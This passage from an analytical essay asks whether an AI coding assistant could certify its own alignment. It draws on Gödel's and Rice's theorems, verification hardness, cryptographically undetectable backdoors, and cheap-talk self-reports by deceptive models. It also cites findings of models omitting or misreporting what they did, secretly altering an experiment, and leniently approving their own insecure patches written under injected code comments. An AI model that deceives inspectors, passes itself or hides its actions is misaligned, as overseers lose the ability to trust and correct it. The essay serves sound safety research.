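*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a related danger. If a policy can prove that a claim would be true if the policy endorsed it, the policy will end up endorsing the claim, and an attacker could choose a harmful claim with this property. The attacker could use "the company will release me" if the company releases whatever the assistant endorses, but could hardly use "I have no trigger", because endorsing that claim doesn't remove the trigger from the weights.

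### Why a proof of one's own consistency would reassure nobody

A consistent system can't prove its own consistency, but such a proof would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that it is consistent. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth*, gives an example. Suppose a system proves both that 91 is prime and that it is not. From "91 is prime" it can infer "91 is prime or 4 is prime". Since it has also proved that 91 is not prime, it can conclude that 4 is prime. The same steps lead to any other statement.

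An inconsistent system can prove any statement, including its own consistency, but by Gödel's second theorem a consistent one cannot prove its own consistency in the standard form. Anyone who receives such a proof should therefore conclude that the system is inconsistent. An assistant's statement that it is aligned doesn't show that it is misaligned, since aligned models can say so too, but it is not evidence of alignment if misaligned models would say it just as readily.

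*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) argues that logicians have drawn too strong a conclusion from Gödel's theorem. For any number n, let C(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic separately proves C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, but Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of the single sentence "for all x, C(x)". According to Artemov, that sentence is stronger than consistency as the mathematician David Hilbert understood it in the 1920s, because in some interpretations of the axioms x also ranges over infinite "numbers" that encode no real proof.

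Artemov instead gives a procedure that constructs a proof of C(n) for any given n, and a proof inside arithmetic that the procedure always succeeds. Given a derivation, the procedure measures how complex its formulas are. Arithmetic can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, though not for all its sentences at once. The procedure uses a definition that covers the derivation's formulas to show that every line is true, and so that the last line is not 0 = 1. More complex derivations need new definitions, so the separate proofs do not combine into a single proof.

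Artemov considers the objection that an inconsistent system could also do all this. He answers that the reassurance comes from an ordinary mathematical argument, which a reader can follow and judge. Turning it into a formal proof inside arithmetic only confirms that it used no outside assumptions. He excludes, for example, a procedure that tests whether n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 and, if so, uses that contradiction to "prove" that n does not. It can be proved in arithmetic that this procedure always succeeds too, but it isn't based on a genuine argument for consistency.

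That is a reasonable answer, but it means that self-certification cannot rely on the formal output alone. Somebody has to understand the argument to tell the honest procedure from the cheating one. Artemov also suggests that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. Even if one accepts his account of consistency, the barrier it removes is a small one, because a consistent system can still be wrong. For example, adding the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to arithmetic produces a system that is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem, but has at least one false theorem. Likewise, a coding assistant with perfectly consistent reasoning could still insert vulnerabilities.

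### What the theorems rule out for alignment

Gödel's theorems imply that a reasoner cannot prove, within its own system, that everything it concludes is true. They do not prevent it from proving particular claims, including claims about itself.

The assistant can check any proof it already has and rely on it. As Artemov explains, if t is a particular proof of a statement F, arithmetic proves "if t is a proof of F, then F". But the assistant can't guarantee in general that every statement it may ever prove is true.

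An AI system that knows its own program can also prove a great deal about it. A language model accepts inputs up to a maximum length and applies a fixed number of arithmetical steps to produce the probabilities of the next word. A proof in arithmetic can establish those probabilities for any one input. Since only finitely many inputs fit, the claim that the model never gives a certain string of code a probability above one in a million has either a proof or a disproof. The proof might be longer than anyone could write down, but that is a practical limit unrelated to Gödel's theorems. The theorems become relevant again if the model works as an agent with unlimited external memory, because a claim about everything it will ever do may then cover infinitely many steps. Many such claims are still provable, such as the claim that a program which prints "hello" forever will never print "goodbye".

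The assistant can also have conditional knowledge. Benacerraf observes that Maud, a machine he imagines, can prove "if I am consistent, then my Gödel sentence is true". Similarly, the assistant could prove "if my axioms are true, then I have no trigger of a given kind". The company can supply the premise that the axioms are true, and if they are those of ordinary arithmetic, it already relies on them for its accounts.

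The theorems pose a serious problem when a system's good behaviour depends on its own proofs. Suppose the assistant releases code only after proving it secure. To prove that it releases only secure code, the assistant would need to prove "if I prove that this code is secure, then it is secure" for every piece of code it might write. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for code that it can already prove secure. A similar difficulty arises when a system must approve a successor that reasons the same way.

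A single system can often avoid the problem by using slightly weaker axioms. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and it can prove that each finite selection of them is reliable in the required sense. If the assistant used only a fixed finite selection for its security proofs, it could use full Peano arithmetic to show that those proofs are trustworthy. It would lose some exotic proofs, but few security audits are likely to need them.

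The theorems also don't rule out inductive evidence. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a short post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Shapiro (2006) points out that if an idealized version of him is Turing machine e, it follows only that he cannot prove it. He might still have very good inductive evidence for it. Gödel allowed for this in 1951, when he said that people could know with empirical, though not mathematical, certainty that a rule produces only correct results.

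In practice, the assistant would believe that the file contains its own weights because the company told it so, and perhaps because a model loaded from the file gave the same answers as it did. The company would estimate the assistant's reliability by planting faults and counting how many the assistant finds.

### Recent papers that apply the theorems to AI

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) is the most careful of these papers. It considers an AI system that examines programs and either determines whether they always finish running or answers "don't know". The system is accurate if its definite answers are never wrong, and its users trust it if they assume that it is accurate. Suppose a program runs the system on the program's own code. If the answer is "always finishes", the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once.

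An accurate system can never answer that this program always finishes, because giving that answer would make it false. The program therefore always finishes, and users who trust the system can prove this in a couple of lines, but the system cannot say so. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an accurate and trusted system falls short of human-level reasoning, which they define as solving every problem that people can provably solve.

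This is the derivation with g again, with the trust of the users in place of known factivity. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it in three ways that matter for certification:

- The result covers harm as well as halting. If the system itself always finishes and causes no harm while it runs, there are programs that its users can prove harmless and that it cannot.
- A time limit does not help. For any number of steps T, there is a program that provably does not finish within T steps, but the system cannot say so unless it runs for nearly T steps itself.
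- Replacing certainty with probabilities does not help either. Even if the system's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the truth, it must decline to answer about some program that provably finishes with a probability of at least 0.99.

These results nevertheless do little damage to certification. In each case the system withholds a favourable verdict that would have been correct, so it loses completeness but remains sound. The programs are also peculiar, since they consult the verifier and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, more speculatively, that programs which call the AI system may not be far-fetched when such systems have general-purpose capabilities. That is fair, and a model that waits to be certified before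 it misbehaves would have much the same structure. But the coding assistant's trigger works the same way whatever an inspector concludes, so this argument gives no reason to think that an accurate inspector would miss it.

Other papers draw conclusions about AI that the theorems don't support by themselves. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) asks whether an agent that predicts how its world will develop can verify that its errors will always stay within a certain bound. This is a claim about all cases, as consistency is, and the paper infers from Gödel's second theorem that the agent is not guaranteed to be able to verify it. But arithmetic proves many claims about all cases, such as that x + 0 = x for every x. To show that a particular claim about errors is unprovable, one would have to connect it to consistency or to some other statement known to be unprovable. The paper also argues that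 at least one of the infinitely many possible agents must face an unprovable truth of this kind. That may well be true, but it doesn't help determine whether a given agent is one of them.

Gumbau Mezquita holds that Gödel's theorems, along with Rice's theorem, rule out verifying even a fixed AI system over an open-ended range of inputs, and that Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules it out for finite hardware. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of a standard logical language, whether some finite structure makes it true. The result depends on allowing structures of any finite size, whereas a particular model on a particular computer has one fixed size. An exhaustive check could therefore, in principle, settle any precise question about that model. Gödel's theorems guarantee that each formal system they apply to has some unprovable truths, but the safety of a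 given model need not be among them.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) also derives limits on alignment from a version of Gödel's theorem, but the unprovable truths in its proof are about how long a program must be to print a given text, not whether the text is harmful.

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) explicitly assumes that the reasoning component of each generative model is a consistent formal theory that includes arithmetic. It follows that every model, however large, leaves some statements undecided and cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The logic is correct, so the only doubt is whether the assumption holds.

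### Whether a trained network is the reasoner the theorems describe

A language model has no list of axioms. It produces text probabilistically, so it may answer yes and then no to the same hard question. If we count everything it might assert as its theorems, along with everything that logically follows, the resulting system is almost certainly inconsistent, and Gödel's theorems place no limit on inconsistent systems.

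People can be inconsistent too. Charlesworth collects many remarks to this effect. One lists eminent logicians (Frege, Curry, Church, Quine and Rosser) who each proposed a serious system of logic that later turned out to be inconsistent. Another concerns Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, the first to be widely accepted, which stood for 11 years before anyone found the flaw. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that 4 is prime, but none of these people came to believe that. Real reasoners don't draw every conclusion that follows from what they have said, so an inconsistency does much less harm in a person or a language model than in a formal system.

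Alan Turing remarked in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, but that theorems like Gödel's do not limit how intelligent a machine may be if it "makes no pretense at infallibility".

A trained network falls outside the theorems because it is fallible. Being finite is a weaker reason, since a version of Löb's theorem applies to proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies this version to a game between two copies of a program. Each copy can read the other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will. If the permitted length is large enough, both find the proof and cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever. The time-limited result of Panigrahy and Sharan supports the same conclusion about finite machines.

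Self-certification is in one sense easier for a fallible model, since nothing in logic prevents it from announcing that all its conclusions are sound. But the announcement is probably false. Suppose that a model gets 99 per cent of its inferences right, that its errors are independent, and that an audit of its weights takes 500 inferences. The chance that it makes no mistakes during the audit is less than 1 per cent. Some mistakes will be harmless and the model may catch others, but the company would be unwise to rely on the report without knowing which mistakes were harmless or caught.

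An ideal reasoner cannot prove its own soundness, but a trained network makes errors and so is not sound to begin with. The practical questions are how often it errs and whether someone else can detect the errors, and both can be measured. If the network wrote its conclusions as proofs in a formal system, the theorems would apply fully to that system, but not to the network. The company would have to trust that the system is consistent, as mathematicians have always done with arithmetic.

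## Why no inspector can certify every system from its weights

Gödel's theorems limit what a reasoner can prove about its own reasoning, but they don't rule out certification by someone else. The theory of computation provides a more general objection, which applies equally to a human expert, a rival company's model and the inspected model itself, even if all of them are perfectly honest.

### A program that does the opposite of its verdict

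According to Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given semantic property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that this covers even a question as simple as whether a program ever outputs the letter X. The theorem also covers "never inserts a security vulnerability", which concerns what a program does and holds for some programs but not others.

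One example is enough to prove it. Suppose somebody has built a verifier, V, that reads any program's code, always finishes, and correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe". A programmer could then write a program, Contrary, that works as follows.

1. Obtain a copy of its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible.
2. Run V on that code.
3. If V answers "safe", insert a vulnerability into the user's software.
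4. If V gives any other answer, write ordinary, secure software.

If V classifies Contrary as safe, Contrary is unsafe, and if V classifies it as unsafe, it is safe. V is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier can exist. The same proof works for any other semantic property. Take one program that has the property and one that lacks it, and make Contrary behave like whichever one makes V's verdict false. Melo and colleagues compare V to a library catalogue that predicts whether each book will have a sequel, which an author can refute by looking up the prediction for her own book and doing the opposite.

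Keeping V secret wouldn't help, because V is supposed to be right about every program, including ones nobody knows how to write. The problem also arises with programs that don't consult V. For example, a program could carry out some unrelated calculation and insert a vulnerability if the calculation ever ends. To classify this program correctly, V would have to determine whether the calculation ends, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all calculations.

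Spivack's *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* presents a computer-checked theorem that no sufficiently expressive system has an internal procedure that correctly certifies the system's own behaviour in every case. Spivack recommends outside evaluators instead, since the theorem does not constrain them. There may be other good reasons to prefer outside evaluators, but Rice's theorem constrains them too, because Contrary can run a copy of an outsider's verifier as easily as one of its own.

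### A verifier that may decline to answer

The proof assumes that V always outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If V can also output "cannot certify", much as Panigrahy and Sharan's system could answer "don't know", the contradiction disappears. V outputs "cannot certify" for Contrary, which then writes secure software. V is still sound, but it is incomplete because it fails to certify a safe system.

A verifier that always declined would be useless, but some sound verifiers can certify some networks. For a small network whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, a verifier can work out the lowest and highest values each unit in the first layer could take, use those ranges to bound the second layer, and so on to the output. If the upper bound on the output is below the danger level, the verifier certifies the network, and otherwise it declines. This takes little longer than running the network, and it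 never certifies wrongly. But the ranges widen from layer to layer, because the method ignores that two units may be unable to reach their maximums at the same time. In a deep network, the final range is often too wide for the verifier to certify anything.

Rice's theorem also doesn't show that any particular program is beyond certification. For a single program, the correct answer is either "safe" or "unsafe", so one of two one-line programs prints it, and the difficulty is knowing which one. The coding assistant needs to be right only about itself. The company must also know that the procedure would have rejected a misaligned assistant, but the models that its training might have produced are a tiny and fairly uniform subset of all programs. Melo and colleagues emphasize that the theorem rules out verifying arbitrary systems, so developers remain free to build systems that are easy to verify.

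### Checking every input

Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory, whereas a language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of limited length. Melo and colleagues observe that if the input is L bits long, an inspector can run the model on all 2^L inputs and apply a judge function J(i, o), which returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i. If J returns 1 every time, the model is aligned by J's definition. They call the problem "decidable, though intractable".

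Intractable is putting it mildly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of inputs that are 1,000 tokens long is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699.

If a trillion trillion computers had each tested a trillion trillion inputs a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered fewer than 10^66 inputs. And 1,000 tokens is a short input. For a million tokens, the number of possible inputs has about 4.7 million digits.

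The judge function J is also a problem. For the coding assistant, J would have to recognise a vulnerability in any code the assistant writes, and whether code is vulnerable is itself a semantic property of a program. The company could use a cautious J that rejects some secure code, but then the company might also reject some secure assistants.

A finite model can also easily become part of a system that isn't finite. An agent runs a model repeatedly, feeding the results of its actions back in, with no guarantee that it will ever stop. If it can also store unlimited notes, Rice's theorem applies again. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They want the limit tight enough to leave about 2^80 possibilities to check, since one megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000.

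Gumbau Mezquita replies that the difficulty remains even if AI systems are restricted to finite machines that halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed finite system, but argues that a system that modifies itself may turn into any of infinitely many others, and that Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that covers them all. Even checking the single system may be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Chess, Gumbau Mezquita's example, is finite and well defined but has about 10^44 positions.

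Melo and colleagues and Gumbau Mezquita disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that a fixed, bounded system can be checked in principle, but that an exhaustive check is infeasible in practice. The claim about all possible systems matters if a model rewrites itself while in use, but not if a company releases one fixed set of weights and discards the certificate when the weights change. The PSPACE-hardness result concerns the hardest specifications that can be written in a certain logical language. Gumbau Mezquita grants that not every specification is so hard, and gives no proof that a useful safety specification would be. The further claim that no sub-exponential method exists if P ≠ PSPACE is too strong, because that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

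### Verifying a network without trying every input

An inspector who has the weights can sometimes establish a fact about infinitely many inputs at once. For example, many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive value unchanged and output zero otherwise, so the inspector knows without testing them that their output is never negative.

The same idea extends to whole networks. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, and once the inspector fixes which units are on, the network is a linear function, whose highest value is easy to find. So the inspector can go through the on/off patterns instead of the inputs. But n units have up to 2^n patterns, and with 300 units that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

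A cleverer method might avoid most of this work, but we have reason to doubt that any method always can. As Agarwal recounts, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even with a simple linear limit on the output. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, so a quick method for one would give a quick method for every problem in the class.

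A network can be this hard to verify because it can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, the task is to make each of several variables true or false so that m clauses all hold, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Let the network's inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For the clause above, ReLU units can compute

min(1, x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃),

which equals 1 if the clause holds. For each variable they can also compute min(x, 1 − x), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. Let the output be the sum of the clause terms minus the sum of the variable terms. The output reaches m if the puzzle has a solution, and otherwise it always stays below m. Anyone who could quickly verify the claim "the output never reaches m" for all such networks could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

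Verification is therefore hard only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved on 28 November. On the same day, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of AI discoveries too dangerous to publish. These rumours do not settle the question, and most experts have long expected that P ≠ NP.

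It follows from this result that an assistant that finds its own trigger can prove it is misaligned by handing over the string, but an assistant with no trigger may have no comparably short proof that none exists. In complexity theory, the search for a violation is NP-complete, while verifying safety belongs to the complementary class, coNP. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying the safety of an AI system's policy is coNP-complete, and warns that for powerful AI the check could take longer than the age of the universe.

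These results describe the worst case. People routinely solve large 3-SAT puzzles that arise in practice, and Agarwal mentions several programs that verify moderately large networks against simple specifications. For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the worst case is even harder. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 proof that verifying even simple properties of one idealised type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete. Such problems can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and this would remain true even if P = NP. Nobody knows how close trained networks come to these worst cases.

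Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, uses 3-SAT to study a different problem with a similar name, in which a model must determine whether it can interpret a list of principles with ambiguous terms consistently. "Helpful", for example, might mean giving users what they request or serving their best interests. If each of n terms has two meanings, there are 2^n combinations, and Young proves that the problem is NP-complete. Young infers that a model which answers such questions quickly cannot be verifying its interpretation completely, but that doesn't follow for lists of ordinary length. Young's own example has three terms and eight combinations, and even 30 terms give only about a billion, which a computer can check quickly. Even a model that interprets its principles consistently could have weights that make it ignore them.

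### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal combines several of these difficulties in a theorem that no verifier can be all three of sound, general and tractable. A general verifier certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover all possible inputs. A tractable verifier finishes in polynomial time. Agarwal says a verifier can have any two of these properties, and gives an example for each pair.

| Properties kept | Property lost | Agarwal's example |
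|---|---|---|
| Soundness and generality | Tractability | Check every linear region of a ReLU network |
| Soundness and tractability | Generality | Check only inputs within a fixed range |
| Generality and tractability | Soundness | Approve any model with a high enough score on a learned measure of human preferences |

The table's examples are weaker than they look. Agarwal says elsewhere that Katz and colleagues' result also holds for restricted input ranges, so restricting the range doesn't make the check quick. A preference score can reject an aligned model, so it isn't general in Agarwal's sense. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out the first pair at any speed. The trivial verifiers that reject everything and accept everything are better examples of the second and third pairs, respectively, since both are fast.

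Agarwal proves the theorem in three parts, each of which shows that two of the properties exclude the third. The first part is enough to prove the theorem, because if a sound and general verifier can't be fast, then no verifier has all three properties. It rests on the hardness results above, and it is the only part that creates a real difficulty for an inspector who reads weights.

The second part, that a sound and fast verifier can't be general, relies on a symmetry. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with the weights attached to them, reorders the network's internal activations but leaves its outputs the same. Agarwal argues that a sound verifier must give both versions the same verdict, though one may be aligned and the other not. As noted earlier, letting the two versions differ in alignment contradicts Agarwal's requirement that alignment depend only on what a system computes.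 Since the main theorem assumes both, no measure of alignment satisfies all its conditions.

Agarwal defends the assumption with four bodies of research, but three of them concern networks that behave alike only in training. In one experiment, researchers trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. The agents learned to run to the end, and kept doing so when the researchers moved the coin. Agents that had learned to seek the coin would have behaved the same way in training but differently after the coin moved, so the two kinds of agent don't have the same outputs on every input.

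The fourth body of research does concern networks with identical outputs, which can reach them by different internal steps. These networks agree on every input, including any that arise in new conditions, so Agarwal is wrong to infer that they may behave differently there. At this point Agarwal's proof excludes, by definition, any measure of alignment that treats the two networks alike. Internal differences could matter if someone trained the networks further, since the networks might then develop differently. But that would be another argument, and it wouldn't help with the swap, which changes neither the outputs nor the effect of further training.

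In the third part, Agarwal argues that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, so someone could alter the network's behaviour on all the others without the verifier noticing. This is a good argument against testing but not against inspection, because altering the behaviour requires altering the weights, and the time needed to read every weight grows only in proportion to the size of the file. The ReLU unit is a simple counterexample, because a glance at its formula is enough to establish a fact about infinitely many inputs.

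So only the first part of the trilemma remains, and it limits verifiers that must be both sound and complete. The company can give up completeness, or it can give up soundness and rely on statistics, as Agarwal suggests. If the assistant passes a million random tests, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million inputs of the kind tested. This wouldn't help much with a trigger that appears in one input in a billion, especially if an attacker can type it at will.

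Agarwal also offers a useful target for interpretability, a description of a network that stays the same when someone reorders its units but differs whenever alignment differs. If reordering can change alignment, as Agarwal assumes, no description could meet both conditions. If alignment depends only on what the network computes, the conditions are compatible, and they describe fairly well what an inspector needs.

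### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect

Worst-case results don't rule out that ordinary networks are easy to inspect. But cryptographers have proved that, in certain networks, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves the weights looking just as they would after honest training.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as adjusting the last digits of the loan amount.

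The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier such that no efficient inspector who can only run the model will find even one input on which it differs from the original. An inspector who can read the weights might notice the added components.

Goldwasser and colleagues' second set of results is about inspectors who have the architecture, the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. They prove that, for two simple kinds of network, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. One kind, random Fourier features, passes the input through a layer of random waves and trains only what comes after. The other has a single hidden layer of random ReLU units. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and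 training method, and tampers only with the choice of random numbers. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for the ReLU network assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a hidden group of mutually connected points in an otherwise random network.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this work in July to networks with many layers. They also describe a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them: people without the key can efficiently outperform those who have it. Their own theorem covers feedforward networks, in which information passes once from input to output, under three constraints:

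- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number, m.
- In the remaining layers, small changes never become very large ones, and large changes never become very small ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

With the backdoor, the trainer can take any input and find a very different one that produces almost the same output. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound shrinks as the first layer compresses more.

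A backdoor can be undetectable even to an inspector with unlimited time, because honestly trained models also contain such pairs of inputs. The inspector could find the pairs, but could not tell from the weights whether the trainer knew one of them in advance, as a dishonest trainer would.

These theorems don't cover the transformers behind today's language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result that extends to some language models, but it relies on an extremely inefficient method of scrambling programs and requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs. The assumptions could also fail, since nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical quantum attack on two encryption standards, though it weakens the mathematics behind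 them only slightly. A practical method for solving all NP problems would have a far larger effect, defeating the lattice assumptions and making ReLU networks easy to verify.

The theorems matter for self-certification because they apply however good the inspector is. Suppose a contractor planted a backdoor in the assistant by a method of this kind. The assistant could be honest, read every weight and use the best possible tools, and still be no better at detecting the backdoor than an inspector who hadn't looked. If the chance of a backdoor was 10 per cent before the inspection, it is still 10 per cent after a clean report. Inspecting itself gives the assistant no advantage, because only the contractor has the key.

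### Planted backdoors and goals that arise in training

People worried about alignment are usually more concerned about goals that nobody intended than about backdoors planted by contractors. The backdoor theorems are much less informative about unintended goals. They prove that an honest training procedure and a secretly altered one produce results that look alike. When a goal arises in honest training, there is no altered procedure, so this comparison doesn't apply.

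Such a goal is also probably easier to find than a hidden backdoor. Hiding a backdoor takes careful design, and Bogdanov and colleagues remark that small changes to a cryptographic system can destroy its security. Ordinary training adjusts weights to improve outputs and uses no secret key. A goal that affects behaviour across many situations must also affect the network's activations in those situations, which interpretability tools can measure, whereas a backdoor can stay inactive until someone supplies the right input.

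This argument is plausible, but it isn't a theorem. Bogdanov and colleagues found that a random compressing layer, which engineers use for ordinary reasons, contains pairs of inputs that no efficient algorithm can find. Those pairs are very different from a goal, but they show that a network can have features that are hard to find even if nobody hid them, so ruling out sabotage doesn't guarantee that an inspector will find everything that matters.

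Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client can reduce the risk of sabotage by supplying the random numbers for training or requiring proof that the trainer drew them fairly. Both measures work only if the client knows exactly what the training procedure should be. They are less reassuring if AI models design that procedure, because a misaligned model could plant a backdoor.

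## What a misaligned inspector's verdict is worth

Suppose that nobody has planted an undetectable backdoor, the worst cases from complexity theory never come up, and the coding assistant can easily read its own weights. The company still has only the assistant's report, and the assistant's honesty is part of what the company wants to find out.

A misaligned assistant may have good reason to write the same report as an aligned one. If it has goals that it could pursue better after release, and it knows that a failing verdict would prevent the release, its best move is to pass itself. This takes little skill, because a clean report need only state that the search found nothing. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Writing "hard-working" on a job application is another example, since any applicant can do it. A degree gives employers some information about an applicant because lazy applicants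 find it harder to get one.

Developers already put models in a similar position. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) relays forecaster Peter Wildeford's complaint that Anthropic, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation.

### How much a pass should change the company's mind

Suppose the company puts the chance that the assistant is aligned at 90 per cent before the inspection, and an aligned assistant passes itself 99 per cent of the time. Let q be the chance that a misaligned assistant passes itself. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of alignment after a pass is

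(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × q).

If misaligned assistants usually find and report their faults, q, the chance that one passes itself, might be 30 per cent, and a pass raises the probability that the assistant is aligned from 90 to about 97 per cent. If they pass themselves as often as aligned ones do, q is 99 per cent and the probability stays at 90 per cent. The company doesn't know which kind of misaligned assistant it might have trained, so it could suppose that half of them report their faults and half lie.

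| How often misaligned assistants pass themselves | Chance of alignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 89% |
| 30% for half of them, 99% for the rest | 93% | 80% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% |

With the even mixture, a pass lowers the company's estimate of the chance of misalignment by only three points, whereas a fail raises it from 10 to about 80 per cent. A fail is stronger evidence because aligned assistants and lying misaligned ones both report a pass, but hardly any assistants except candid misaligned ones report a fail.

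This depends on false confessions being rare. If aligned assistants failed themselves 10 per cent of the time, perhaps to appear thorough, a fail would raise the estimated chance of misalignment to only about 28 per cent. The company would then need to check the confession, which is easy if it includes a trigger string but hard if it is only vague self-criticism.

Repeating the inspection can raise the company's confidence only so far. If a misaligned assistant reports its findings honestly but has an independent 30 per cent chance of missing its fault each time, ten inspections will almost certainly expose it. But they won't expose one that lies about its findings, so however many times the assistant passes, the company can never be more than about 95 per cent confident that it is aligned.

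Inspection also raises the share of liars among misaligned assistants, from half before inspection to about three-quarters of those that pass. A company that discards every model that fails and trains another will mostly remove the candid ones, and if it trained models not to confess, it might turn candid models into liars.

All these figures are invented, and q would be hard to measure. Planting faults in copies of the assistant shows how often it finds and reports them when it has no reason to hide them. A deceptive assistant that recognised the planted faults as tests could report every one and still not disclose its own goals.

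### Lying and leaving things out

An inspector can mislead the company without stating anything false. A report on a large model can include only some of the millions of findings, so the inspector could accurately describe a thousand harmless features and omit a harmful one.

There is some evidence that models would give misleading reports or conceal what they had done. Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025), in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, showed experimentally that language models can produce misleading explanations of what parts of a network represent. Anthropic's alignment blog describes a model that objected to an experiment, secretly altered it and admitted this only when asked directly, although several other models disclosed their unauthorised changes.

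Omission seems to be much more common than outright falsehood. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that in 0.18 per cent of episodes in a set of training environments, the model's final account of its work clearly contradicted what it had done. In a separate test, researchers gave it coding tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files, and it used the solution without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because they come from different tasks and the classifier behind the 0.18 per cent flags only blatant cases. Still, a company that checks only whether the statements in a report are true would be checking for what seems to be the rarer problem.

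### Leniency towards one's own work

People tend to defend choices they have already made, even when they have nothing to hide. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They had 10 models rate actions for correctness or risk, and varied where in the conversation the action appeared. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated an action it had just produced, either within the same reply or in answer to a follow-up question.

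One of their four main datasets consists of real programming problems, chosen because a weaker model had failed to solve them. The model wrote a patch and rated its correctness, and the researchers ran the project's own tests to see whether it worked. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen working patch was rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in answer to a follow-up question, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply as the patch. The score fell mainly because the model gave broken patches higher ratings, which is the most harmful kind of leniency.

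Another dataset closely resembles the case of the coding assistant. The researchers hid comments in code that posed as a maintainer's instructions and encouraged the model to write insecure code. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, and asked it whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it had written it earlier in the same conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself.

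This can happen without the models scheming. Explicitly telling a model that it had written the patch usually shifted its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the layout of the conversation implied that the model was the author, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Giving one model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. Starting a new conversation avoids it, as Khullar and colleagues point out, so this is one of the easier problems to fix.

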